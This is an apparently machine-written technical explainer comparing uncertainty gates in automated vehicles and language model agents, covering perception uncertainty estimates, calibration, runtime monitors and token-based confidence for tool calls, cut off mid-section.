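# Uncertainty-gated fallback in driving systems and in language model agents

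## What an uncertainty gate is, in a car and in a language model agent

An uncertainty gate is a rule that lets a machine carry on while its estimated uncertainty is low and switches it to a safer behaviour, the fallback, when the estimate is high. In an automated vehicle, the gate can stop the car, call for advice or hand control to a person. Researchers now also build gates into language model agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps by calling software tools and reading the results. The gates in both machines have the same parts and can fail in the same places, though the machines have little else in common.

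Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other cities, programs its cars to treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then cross in turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the car may occasionally also request a confirmation check, and then it has to wait for the answer.

A user asks a language model agent to grant Alice Smith delivery access to a building. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* to show why an agent needs a way to stop. If the directory lists three people with that name, an agent without an uncertainty gate picks one and may let in a stranger, whereas an agent with a gate asks the user which one they mean.

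Both gates have four parts. The first is an estimate of how likely the next action is to be wrong. If a request could equally well mean any of three people named Alice, for example, a random pick is wrong two times in three. The second is a rule for deciding, from that estimate, whether to fall back. The simplest rule is a threshold: continue if the uncertainty *u* is at or below a limit *τ*, and otherwise fall back. The third is the fallback action. Autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure, Fortune (2025) reported, while the agent writes a question. The fourth is the person or system that answers, which may be the user, a stronger model or a remote assistant (a person elsewhere who advises the car without steering it).

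One weak part can make the gate fail. If the agent's estimate is too high, say 99% for the first Alice on the list, the agent won't ask which Alice the user meant, even if the user would be happy to answer. A car with a good estimate and a sensible rule can still block the road if nobody replies to its request for help, as some of Waymo's did when requests piled up during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

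### The driving stack and who takes over

Engineers describe an automated driving system as a stack of stages. Sensing collects camera images, radar returns and laser range measurements. Perception uses this data to identify and locate objects in the scene, such as cyclists and parked vans. Prediction estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path, and the controls steer and brake to follow it.

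Uncertainty can arise at any stage, but much of the work concerns perception. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who is in fact standing still. The software can use the sensor data to compute a probability for each possible state, such as 80% standing and 20% about to step out. Or it can output only its best guess, in which case engineers have to estimate the uncertainty from past test results. A planner that receives only the best guess has no uncertainty estimate computed from the current scene that could trigger a fallback.

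Who handles the uncertainty depends on the level of automation. The usual scale runs from 0 to 5 and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International. Three of the levels matter here.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who raises the alarm | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, while the system steers, brakes and accelerates | The driver | The driver, at once |
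| 3 | The system | The system, through a transition demand; the human must also react to obvious failures such as a burst tyre | The human in the driver's seat, while the system drives on for at least several seconds |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a stable stop without help |

A transition demand is the vehicle's request that the human take over, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". The levels differ in how many of the gate's four parts the machine supplies. At level 2, the human estimates the uncertainty and intervenes when needed. At level 3, the machine estimates the uncertainty and decides whether to issue a transition demand, and the human responds. A level 4 system can't rely on a response, since its passenger may be asleep. It must be able to reach what the standard calls a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state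 for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue the trip.

Regulators apply different rules to levels 2 and 3. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules require these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. They apply to level 3 and above, while other instruments cover driver assistance such as lane keeping, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

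A level means little without the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For example, a shuttle on a fenced track and a taxi in city traffic can both be level 4. Systems at levels 3 and 4 have to monitor the boundary of this domain themselves, and the boundary is not always sharp. SAE International describes a level 3 motorway feature whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of faded paint, the system can manage with its map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay obscured for longer, it issues a transition demand. In practice, then, the limit depends on the car's own estimate of what its cameras can make out.

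### The agent loop

A language model agent works in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, receives an observation (whatever the tool returns) and reasons again with the observation in view. Bonagiri and colleagues write the whole run, or trajectory, as a sequence of actions *a* and observations *ω*:

*τ<sub>N</sub>* = (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *ω*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>N</sub>*, *ω<sub>N</sub>*)

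(This *τ* is unrelated to the threshold above.) In the Alice errand, *a*<sub>1</sub> is a directory search, *ω*<sub>1</sub> is a list of three names, and *a*<sub>2</sub> is the call that unlocks the door. The gate belongs between *ω*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. By then the agent needs a fallback among its available actions. Bonagiri and colleagues added an explicit option to quit, which the standard set-up they started from lacked.

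They also used no numerical score. They instructed their agents when to quit and treated the decision to quit as the sign of uncertainty. This combines the uncertainty estimate and the decision rule in one step, which makes the gate easy to add but hard to inspect. When such an agent wrongly proceeds, an engineer cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the ambiguity or detected it and continued.

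*From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), points out that small errors build up over an agent's cycle of thought, action and observation. A single question and answer does not have this problem. If the agent picks the wrong Alice at step two, it treats her employee number as fact by step five, and the later steps may not look doubtful.

### Uncertainty that more data could reduce, and uncertainty that it could not

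Textbooks divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. For example, a perception system trained on few images of people on mobility scooters will have high uncertainty about them until its makers add more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, which lacks the information needed for an answer. If a child is standing behind a parked van, the camera cannot see most of the child, and more training images will not make the hidden part visible.

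A small calculation shows why a gate might need to tell them apart. Suppose a model must predict a yes-or-no event and gives 50%. It may have learned that the event is a fair coin toss. Or its training may have left two candidate explanations, equally plausible, of which one makes the event certain and the other makes it impossible. A common formula splits the total uncertainty, measured as entropy *H*, into two terms:

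*H*(*y*) = E[*H*(*y* | *θ*)] + *I*(*y*; *θ*)

Here *y* is the outcome and *θ* is the candidate explanation. The first term is the average uncertainty that remains within each candidate (aleatoric), and the second is the disagreement between candidates (epistemic). The sum is 1 + 0 bits for the fair coin and 0 + 1 bits for the two rival explanations. A gate that uses only the total stops in both cases, although further evidence would resolve the uncertainty only between the rival explanations.

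The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty give different results for the two rival explanations. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations still possible, since only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar cases the model has seen. The paper also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so a gate gains little from using both estimates instead of one.

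Their other objection applies to the Alice example. No amount of training data would tell the model which Alice the user means, so the textbook definition classes the uncertainty as irreducible, even though one question to the user would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues propose a separate category, underspecification uncertainty, for cases in which the user has left out information or has not fully defined the task. Similarly, the car can creep forward until the space behind the van comes into view. When choosing a fallback, it is therefore probably most useful to know which available action would reduce the uncertainty, however that uncertainty is classified.

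### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of success: of the cases given 90%, about 90% should turn out right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the cases into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of cases:

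ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × |share right<sub>b</sub> − average confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right cases above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right case has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

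Ten cases are enough to pull the two apart. Say an agent handles ten requests and gets six right. It gave 95% confidence to each of the six and 85% to each of the four it got wrong. There are 24 ways to pair a right case with a wrong one, and the right one ranks higher in all of them, so AUROC is 1. Calibration is dreadful. In the 95% bin the agent was always right, a gap of 5 points. In the 85% bin it was always wrong, a gap of 85 points. ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. (The choice of bins matters. Put all ten cases in one bin and the figure drops to 0.31, because average confidence is 91% and accuracy 60%.)

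A gate with its threshold at 90% would stop all four errors and none of the successes, but the operator has to know to set it there. An operator who takes the confidence numbers at face value and accepts anything from 80% up will let all four errors through. The opposite failure occurs if all ten cases get 60% confidence. ECE is then zero, but AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the errors from the successes.

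Zhang and colleagues describe work by Taubenfeld and colleagues on choosing among several lines of reasoning that a model has produced for one question. Confidence methods with good overall calibration often struggled to tell the right lines from the wrong ones, and a score that separated them better was more useful even when it was too high. For a gate, discrimination limits what any threshold can achieve, while calibration lets an operator choose the threshold without first collecting many labelled failures. Agents tend to be overconfident, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes systematic overconfidence as a recurring caveat in research on agents that ask for help.

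Both measures describe a score on a particular set of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system meets and those on which its makers trained or calibrated it. Czarnecki and Salay give the example of a car whose sensors are mounted at a slightly different angle, or calibrated differently, from those that recorded the training data. An agent's developers might set the 90% threshold on the records of a small firm where every name is unique, and a customer might then install the agent at a hospital with three people named Alice Smith. If the agent's wrong picks now come with 95% confidence, the threshold that caught every error at the firm will catch none at the hospital, and the gate will not detect the change.

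### Uncertainty, stakes and faults

Many stops don't depend on confidence. An agent that asks before every payment will ask even when it is 99.9% sure, because the trigger is how much harm a mistake could do. ToolEmu, the simulated test environment that Bonagiri and colleagues used, similarly marks an agent down for carrying out a risky tool call without the user's permission, and its grade depends on both the severity and the likelihood of the potential harm.

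Faults are a third trigger. In an example from SAE International, when a radar fails in a level 3 car, the system issues a transition demand and slows down while the human gets ready to take over. The fallback can also depend on the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, suggests that a car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might stop where it is.

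The driving standards don't explicitly mention uncertainty in their definition of fallback. SAE International uses the word only for the response to a system failure or to leaving the operational design domain. Remote assistance is much closer to an uncertainty gate. For example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

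Real systems mix the triggers. In one instruction, Bonagiri and colleagues told their agents to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences from any available action, which tests both confidence and stakes. A fault detector or a rule about payments can work even when the confidence score is worthless, so stopping at the right moment doesn't show that a machine's uncertainty estimate is good.

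In its account of the outage, Waymo has not said whether a confidence score or a prewritten list of conditions triggers its cars' requests for confirmation checks at dark traffic lights. Waymo describes the checks as protocols that it set up out of caution in its early deployment, which sounds like a fixed rule about a risky kind of junction. Yet the cars request a check only occasionally, so something must distinguish the dark lights that trigger a request from those that don't.

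## How driving systems estimate perception uncertainty

A car drives towards a parked van at dusk, with a pedestrian half hidden behind the van. The camera image shows only the pedestrian's head, one shoulder and one arm. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up a few reflections from the same place. The image and the reflections make up one frame, and the car has to process many frames a second.

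An object detector, which is a neural network, turns each camera frame into a list of objects. Its base network converts the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that encode patterns such as edges and limbs. The detection head then computes a score for each object class and the corners of a bounding box at many candidate positions. A clean-up step drops low-scoring candidates and merges duplicates. Tracking software links the remaining boxes to those from earlier frames and passes them to the planner.

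Engineers can estimate uncertainty at each of these points. A novelty score measures how much the raw frame or the feature maps differ from the training data. The detection head supplies class probabilities and can also supply a margin of error for the box. With dropout or an ensemble, the system processes the same frame several times and compares the results. After detection, the system can also check the result against the other sensors, earlier frames and the map.

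### Class probabilities and their entropy

For each candidate, the detection head computes a raw score *z<sub>c</sub>* for every class *c*. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p<sub>c</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>c</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

Say the result for the figure behind the van is 60% pedestrian, 30% cyclist and 10% traffic cone. Entropy condenses the three numbers into one:

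*H* = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>* = 1.30 bits

It would be 0 if one class had 100%, and 1.58, the maximum for three classes, if each had a third.

Entropy takes almost no extra computation, since the detector already computes the probabilities, but those probabilities are often too high. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn that engineers cannot use a network's scores as they are to detect failures, because the network can be wrong with high confidence. Softmax also divides the full 100% among the classes the makers chose. One example in their survey is a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose training data had no class for dogs. The most probable class is then wrong, and its probability may still be high.

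### Repeated passes and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves the switching on when the car is driving. The software runs the same frame through the network *T* times, with different units off each time, and averages the probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*, *W<sub>t</sub>*)

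Here *x* is the frame, *y* is the class and *W<sub>t</sub>* is the set of weights left in pass *t*. An ensemble uses the same average, but over separate networks trained from different random starting points. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that dropout usually takes 10 to 50 passes, while five networks are enough for an ensemble.

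The average alone hides whether the networks agree. Suppose three networks classify the pedestrian as follows, with the probabilities in the order pedestrian, cyclist, cone:

| | All three unsure | Each sure of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 33%, 33%, 33% | 98%, 1%, 1% |
| Network B | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1%, 98%, 1% |
| Network C | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1%, 1%, 98% |
| Average | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
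| Entropy of the average | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Average of the three entropies | 1.58 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Disagreement (the difference) | 0 bits | 1.42 bits |

When all three are unsure, the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, because the frame shows too little of the pedestrian. When each is sure of a different answer, the uncertainty is mainly epistemic, and more images of half-hidden people would help reduce it. Experiments cited by Kirchhof and colleagues found that the two kinds are rarely this easy to separate in practice.

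In object detection, each pass produces its own list of boxes, and the software has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested dropout and ensembles on nuScenes, a dataset of busy street scenes, and found that matching boxes was difficult where objects stood close together. Both methods were less accurate than single-pass methods, and their uncertainty estimates were mainly overconfident. Adding more passes did not improve the results. Earlier tests had used a simpler dataset with only cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

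### Distributions over probabilities

An evidential network tries to get similar information from a single pass. It outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. In a common version, the network computes an amount of evidence *e<sub>c</sub>* ≥ 0 for each of *K* classes, and the rest follows:

*α<sub>c</sub>* = *e<sub>c</sub>* + 1,  *S* = Σ<sub>c</sub> *α<sub>c</sub>*,  *p<sub>c</sub>* = *α<sub>c</sub>* / *S*,  *u* = *K* / *S*

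When an object is unlike anything the network has seen and there is no evidence for any of the three classes, each probability is a third and the uncertainty *u* is 1. When an object looks equally like a pedestrian, a cyclist and a cone, with 99 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still a third, but *u* is 3/300, or 0.01. Nobody labels images with the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn it indirectly, and it can still produce a large *e<sub>c</sub>* for something unfamiliar.

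### The variance of a box

The planner also needs to know where the pedestrian is. A detector can output a variance *σ*<sup>2</sup> alongside each box coordinate *μ*, and engineers train it to minimise

*L* = (*y* − *μ*)<sup>2</sup> / (2*σ*<sup>2</sup>) + ½ log *σ*<sup>2</sup>

where *y* is the true coordinate. A large variance shrinks the first term, which penalises the error, but increases the second. If the boxes for half-hidden people are typically off by half a metre, the loss is lowest when *σ* is also about half a metre. The network therefore learns to give wide margins for such people, even though the training labels contain only positions.

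An ensemble adds the networks' disagreement about position to the average variance they predict. If three networks place the edge of the pedestrian 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres from the van, each with a *σ* of 0.2 metres, the average predicted variance is 0.040 square metres and the variance among the three positions is 0.027. The total is 0.067 square metres, a standard deviation of 26 centimetres, which could affect whether the car judges that it has room to pass.

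### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

When Volvo tested automated driving in Australia in 2017, it found that a system trained on deer and elk could not cope with kangaroos, according to the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*. A novelty score should pick up such cases without a class for kangaroos. One method fits a probability density to the feature maps of the training images and scores each new frame by how improbable its features *z* are:

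*s*(*x*) = −log *p*(*z*(*x*))

Czarnecki and Salay describe an alternative, the autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. A still simpler monitor records the range of values that each unit reached in training and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range.

Novelty is only a rough guide to error, because a pedestrian in an unusual coat may be easier to detect than an ordinary one behind a van. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors this way on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. Their best novelty score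 reached an AUROC of 0.729. A monitor trained on examples of failure, using the same kind of internal features, reached 0.780. A third monitor, which used only the confidence values and lane shapes from the finished map, did best with 0.825.

### What each estimate costs in computing time

Feng and colleagues timed several methods on the same detector and graphics card. The last column below shows how far a car travelling at 50 km/h moves between results, calculated from each method's frame rate.

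| Method | Frames per second | Metres per frame at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| Predicted variance | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| Predicted variance with ten dropout passes | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 3.4 to 6.1 | 2.3 to 4.1 |

At two or three frames per second, the pedestrian could step out from behind the van before the next estimate arrives. The hardware in this test is old, but computing time still grows in proportion to the number of passes, which *GroupEnsemble* (2026) describes as often prohibitive for driving. Running the networks in parallel saves time but takes more memory, roughly one copy of the model per network, as *Trust It or Not* (2026) points out in a study of 3D reconstruction. That paper proposes an evidential method that needs one model and one pass.

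Replacing repeated sampling with a direct calculation can save a lot of computation. *Calibrated and Efficient Sampling-Free Confidence Estimation for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) replaced 50 random samples per pixel with a formula, which made two lidar networks run 15 and 18 times faster. The computation needed for a novelty score depends on the method. An autoencoder requires running a second network, while a density score reuses feature maps that the detector has already computed.

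### Seven sources of perceptual uncertainty

Czarnecki and Salay's framework helps show which causes of error these estimates can reflect. It connects the real scene, the sensor data, and the concept the system has to recognise, such as "pedestrian". Seven factors can weaken these connections. This table illustrates them using the figure behind the van.

| Factor | Example | Should the car assess it while driving? |
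|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | Is someone pushing a bicycle a pedestrian? | No |
| Coverage of situations in development | Few training images show people behind vans | No |
| The situation itself | The van hides the legs | Yes |
| Sensor properties | The lidar returns only a few points | Yes |
| Labelling | Human labellers disagree about where the hidden part of the body ends | No |
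| The trained model | The network has learned to rely on legs | Yes |
| Match between training and operation | The camera has slipped out of alignment | Yes |

Ensembles and dropout estimate uncertainty in the trained model, and novelty scores estimate how well operating conditions match the training data. The three factors marked "No" arise during development, and engineers have to deal with them at that stage, for example by counting how often labellers disagree. These factors can also make the estimates made on the road less reliable. If labellers regularly skipped mostly hidden people, all five networks in an ensemble would learn to ignore them, and the networks' agreement would wrongly indicate low uncertainty. The framework comes from a position paper and does not include measurements of how much each factor contributes.

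### Checks that don't ask the network about itself

The van can use its lidar to check the camera's result for the pedestrian. If the lidar detects a solid object a metre away and the camera's detector finds nothing there, at least one of them is wrong, however confident either may be. *LFA* (2026) lists checking for such disagreement between sensors or algorithms as one of the main ways to catch detector failures, but notes that it needs the extra equipment or software. Engineers can also compare several outputs computed from one camera. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) covers work by Klingner and colleagues, who used mismatches between edges in the image, the estimated depth map and the labelled regions to detect deliberate tampering with the image.

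Consistency over time is another check. Tracking software can keep a running probability that an object exists and update it with each frame by Bayes' rule. Suppose the probability for the pedestrian starts at 50%, and the detector finds 70% of people in such positions but also reports someone in 10% of empty ones. After one detection, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%

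If the detector finds nothing in the next frame, the estimate falls to 70%. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is optimistic here because the van hides the same legs in every frame.

Many automated vehicles carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. If the cameras can't find a traffic light that is on the map, the car may have misjudged its position, something may be blocking the view, or a camera may be failing. The map doesn't include pedestrians, so the car can't use it to confirm that there is one behind a van.

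Driving systems also monitor the health of their sensors. The tracking software predicts each measurement before it arrives, and a sensor whose readings keep falling outside the expected range has probably degraded. This check detects a fault only after it has begun. Ferreira and colleagues mention hardware defects such as noise and shifted pixels, which engineers can handle by adjusting the sensor or switching to a backup. A car that uses two cameras for depth perception can still recognise objects if one fails, but it must then get distances from the lidar or radar.

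### The object that nobody detected

Uncertainty scores are attached to detections, so an object the detector misses has no score. Suppose a pedestrian is behind a van, and the best candidate box for the pedestrian has a confidence of 8%. If the clean-up step discards every box below 30%, the box's entropy and variance are lost with it. The planner then receives a list with the van and no pedestrian, just as it would if nobody were there. In an ensemble, another network may still detect the pedestrian. If every network misses the pedestrian, there are no boxes to compare, so their disagreement cannot be computed.

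In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) use the term "existential uncertainty" for doubt about whether the system has found every relevant object. They note that detection rates often fall below two thirds in poor visibility.

Common tests of uncertainty estimates also exclude missed objects. Feng and colleagues measured the quality of the predicted distributions only on detections that overlapped well with a real object. Advani and colleagues excluded frames in which none of LaneSegNet's lanes matched a real lane, so their figures do not cover its worst failures. Only one of the 16 monitors in Schotschneider and colleagues' table targets missed objects. That monitor, by Yatbaz and colleagues, checks for patterns inside a lidar detector that tend to accompany a miss, and can warn that the detector has probably missed something in the frame. It worked better with the detector's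 early layers than with its final ones.

Another approach attaches uncertainty to places instead of objects. An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into cells and can mark each as free, occupied or unknown. The strip behind the van would be marked unknown whether or not anyone is standing there. In a related approach, *SUPER-AD* (2025) uses a learned map of the system's confidence that each patch of ground is drivable. A planner that slows down for unknown cells doesn't need to detect the pedestrian first, but it will also slow down for many vans with nobody behind them.

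### A system that monitors its own detector

*SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined several of these ideas in one working system. SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. The main test case was a street sweeper in a striped uniform, whom a detector can mistake for a traffic cone.

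Five copies of the detector YOLOv5, each trained from a different random start, process every image in parallel. The system averages their probabilities for each of 11 classes. YOLOv5 answers a separate yes-or-no question for each class, so the probabilities need not add up to one, and the entropy is a sum over the 11 questions:

*E* = −Σ<sub>c</sub> [*p<sub>c</sub>* log *p<sub>c</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*) log(1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*)]

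If only *d* of the five networks detect the object, the system raises the entropy:

*E*\* = *E* × (1 + 0.1 × (5 − *d*))

An object that two networks detect and three miss therefore gets an uncertainty score 30% higher. The increase matters because, as the three-network example showed, the entropy of the averaged prediction can't distinguish networks that are all unsure from networks that disagree. Scores from 1.2 to 1.6 count as medium, and scores above 1.6 count as high.

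The warnings were right 97.71% of the time on a single 538-frame video of the situation that the system was built for. When the sweeper squatted with their back to the car, the detectors often reported a cone, but with high entropy. A broader test covered about 4,000 objects in more than 1,000 difficult images, including scenes with rain, snow and poor light. Accuracy in that test was 90.0%, and the false-alarm rate was 10.8%. The five networks ran at about 30 frames per second on live camera images, much faster than the ensembles that Feng and colleagues had timed.

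The planner keeps a larger distance from people than from cones. At medium entropy it treats the object as a person regardless of the label, and at high entropy it adds a further margin. In one simulated run at 54 km/h, a planner that used only the label "cone" drove straight past the sweeper, while the planner that also used the entropy moved over. Peng and colleagues ran the control software on real hardware but simulated the car, and had not tested the system on the road.

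More recent work supports passing the uncertainty on to later stages. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two combinations of prediction and planning software in simulations that respond to the car's actions. The version that received the uncertainty about each object's class handled complex situations better.

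### Making a manoeuvre safer than its percepts

Fränzle and Hein assume that perception will remain far less reliable than the public expects a car to be. They argue that a manoeuvre can still be safe because the condition it depends on combines many separate observations (percepts), and some errors in them make no difference. A car that must swerve around debris doesn't have to classify the object as a tyre or a box, and its estimate of where the object ends can be slightly wrong.

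In their worked example, a car checks 15 grid cells for a flat obstacle that always covers exactly six. For each cell, the classifier detects an obstacle 85% of the time when there is one and reports one 20% of the time when there is none. The car could react if at least one cell looks occupied, or it could wait until *k* cells do. On an error-free grid, every *k* from 1 to 6 gives the same answer, but the classifier's errors make them very different:

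| Cells required (*k*) | False alarm on an empty road | Detection of one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells cuts false alarms by a factor of 16, to less than a third of the rate for a single cell. Fränzle and Hein show how standard optimisation software could choose the version of a condition that detects the most real cases while keeping false alarms below a set limit. They had not implemented the method when they published it.

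The gains depend on the stated assumption that errors in different cells are independent. But neighbouring cells share the same glare, shadow and network. In the extreme case, where all 15 cells are right or wrong together, the false-alarm rate is 20% and the detection rate is 85% for every *k*. The pedestrian behind the van is close to that case, because a network that fails to recognise a half-hidden person will probably miss the person in every cell they occupy.

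Conditions of the form "no one is in the way" are even harder. As first written, such a condition requires every relevant cell to be correct, so it can be more fragile than any single observation. Rewriting it can help, but this again involves a tradeoff. With *k* = 1, the car would almost never overlook a person who covered six cells if the errors were independent, but it would also brake on nearly every empty road.

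### End-to-end driving models

Fränzle and Hein's method needs a written condition and a list or grid of observations. An end-to-end model uses one network, trained to turn sensor data into a planned path, and may not produce a separate detection of the pedestrian to score. Researchers therefore also estimate uncertainty from the path. The model in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates a set of possible paths for each scene. If some swing wide of the van and others pass close to it, the spread indicates uncertainty. A simple rule based on this uncertainty raised the model's driving score in a simulator by 1.7%.

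Advani and colleagues tested whether the internal values of VAD, an end-to-end planner, help predict its failures. They defined failure as a planned path that was off by more than two metres on average. A monitor with access to 512 internal values predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.868. Another monitor used only 24 numbers, which described the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, and reached 0.924. Adding the internal values to these 24 numbers brought no clear improvement.

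The comparison is partly circular, since the error is calculated from the same planned path that the simpler monitor receives. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it for other failures, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road, and the internal values again added no clear improvement. However, none of the 24 numbers directly describes the pedestrian. The simpler monitor may have learned which speeds and turns tend to go wrong. That would be useful on average but would not reveal that someone is standing behind this van.

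### What operators disclose

Nearly all of these figures come from research models tested on public datasets or in simulators. Fränzle and Hein describe manufacturers' and suppliers' systems as "highly proprietary", and in its account of the outage, Waymo does not name the signal behind its cars' confirmation checks.

Companies that test self-driving cars in California report when a human had to take over and why. Peng and colleagues cite 3,695 such takeovers from 2020, about 90% of which happened because the software was not good enough for the situation. Perception accounted for 14% of those and planning for 35%. Companies assigned these causes afterwards, and the figures don't show whether the car's own uncertainty was high before the human stepped in. An outsider would need to know that to judge the uncertainty estimate.

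## How language model agents estimate their own uncertainty

Outsiders can test a language model agent far more easily than a driverless car. Anyone can download an open model, give it a few hundred tasks and compare its confidence with its results. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. The strongest models are harder to study because their providers tend not to disclose these probabilities, as Ye, Aichberger and colleagues note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026).

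Engineers can base an estimate on these probabilities or on several other signals:

| Estimate | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token the model wrote | Almost none |
| Stated confidence, in words or numbers | Text output only | About one line of text per step |
| Probability that the answer is "True" | Token probabilities | One short query |
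| Agreement among *k* sampled answers | Text output only | *k* times the generation |
| Classifier trained on activations | The model's internal values, and examples with known outcomes | Almost none after training |

Stated confidence is the easiest estimate to obtain, since the agent only has to add a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the result depends on how the prompt is worded and that models tend to give high, round numbers. The statement is also ordinary generated text, so it need not reflect the computation that produced the action.

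*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to estimate the chance that a coding agent's whole trajectory solved its task. The model produces these numbers as it writes, so a live system doesn't have to run it again to get them. The classifier that makes the estimate may fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### One tool call, three estimates

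Suppose an agent is asked to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the directory returns three people with that name. The agent writes a 12-token call that grants access to employee 1147. The model gave a probability of 99.5% to each of eleven tokens, mostly brackets and argument names, and 80% to the token that picks the employee.

The usual token score adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities:

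*u* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p<sub>i</sub>*

Summing the logarithms of the token probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 76% for the whole call. Averaging the logarithms gives about 98% per token, and using only the least likely token gives 80%. Ye and colleagues compared these three methods on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The sum was best at ranking right calls above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined tasks. The average greatly overstated the chance that a call was right, because most tokens in a call are nearly certain whether or not the call is right.

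In one real error, a model looking up the value of a Rodin sculpture added the argument "year=1882", which the function doesn't accept. The token "year" was one of the few whose probability was not close to 1. Including only the tokens that involve a real choice in the sum cut its calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091 but left its ranking about the same.

For the second estimate, the software draws ten versions of the Alice call. Suppose eight choose employee 1147 and one chooses each of the other two Alices. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, groups samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, which is 0.92 bits here. If three of the eight listed the arguments in a different order, comparing the raw text would count them as a separate answer and give 1.69 bits. Parsing the calls before comparing them avoids this. In Ye and colleagues' tests, parsing raised the AUROC from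 0.72 to 0.74, still no better than the sum from a single call. Sampling provides less information about function calls than about factual questions because the samples vary less. Ten samples contained an average of 3.4 distinct meanings for function calls and 6.4 for factual questions.

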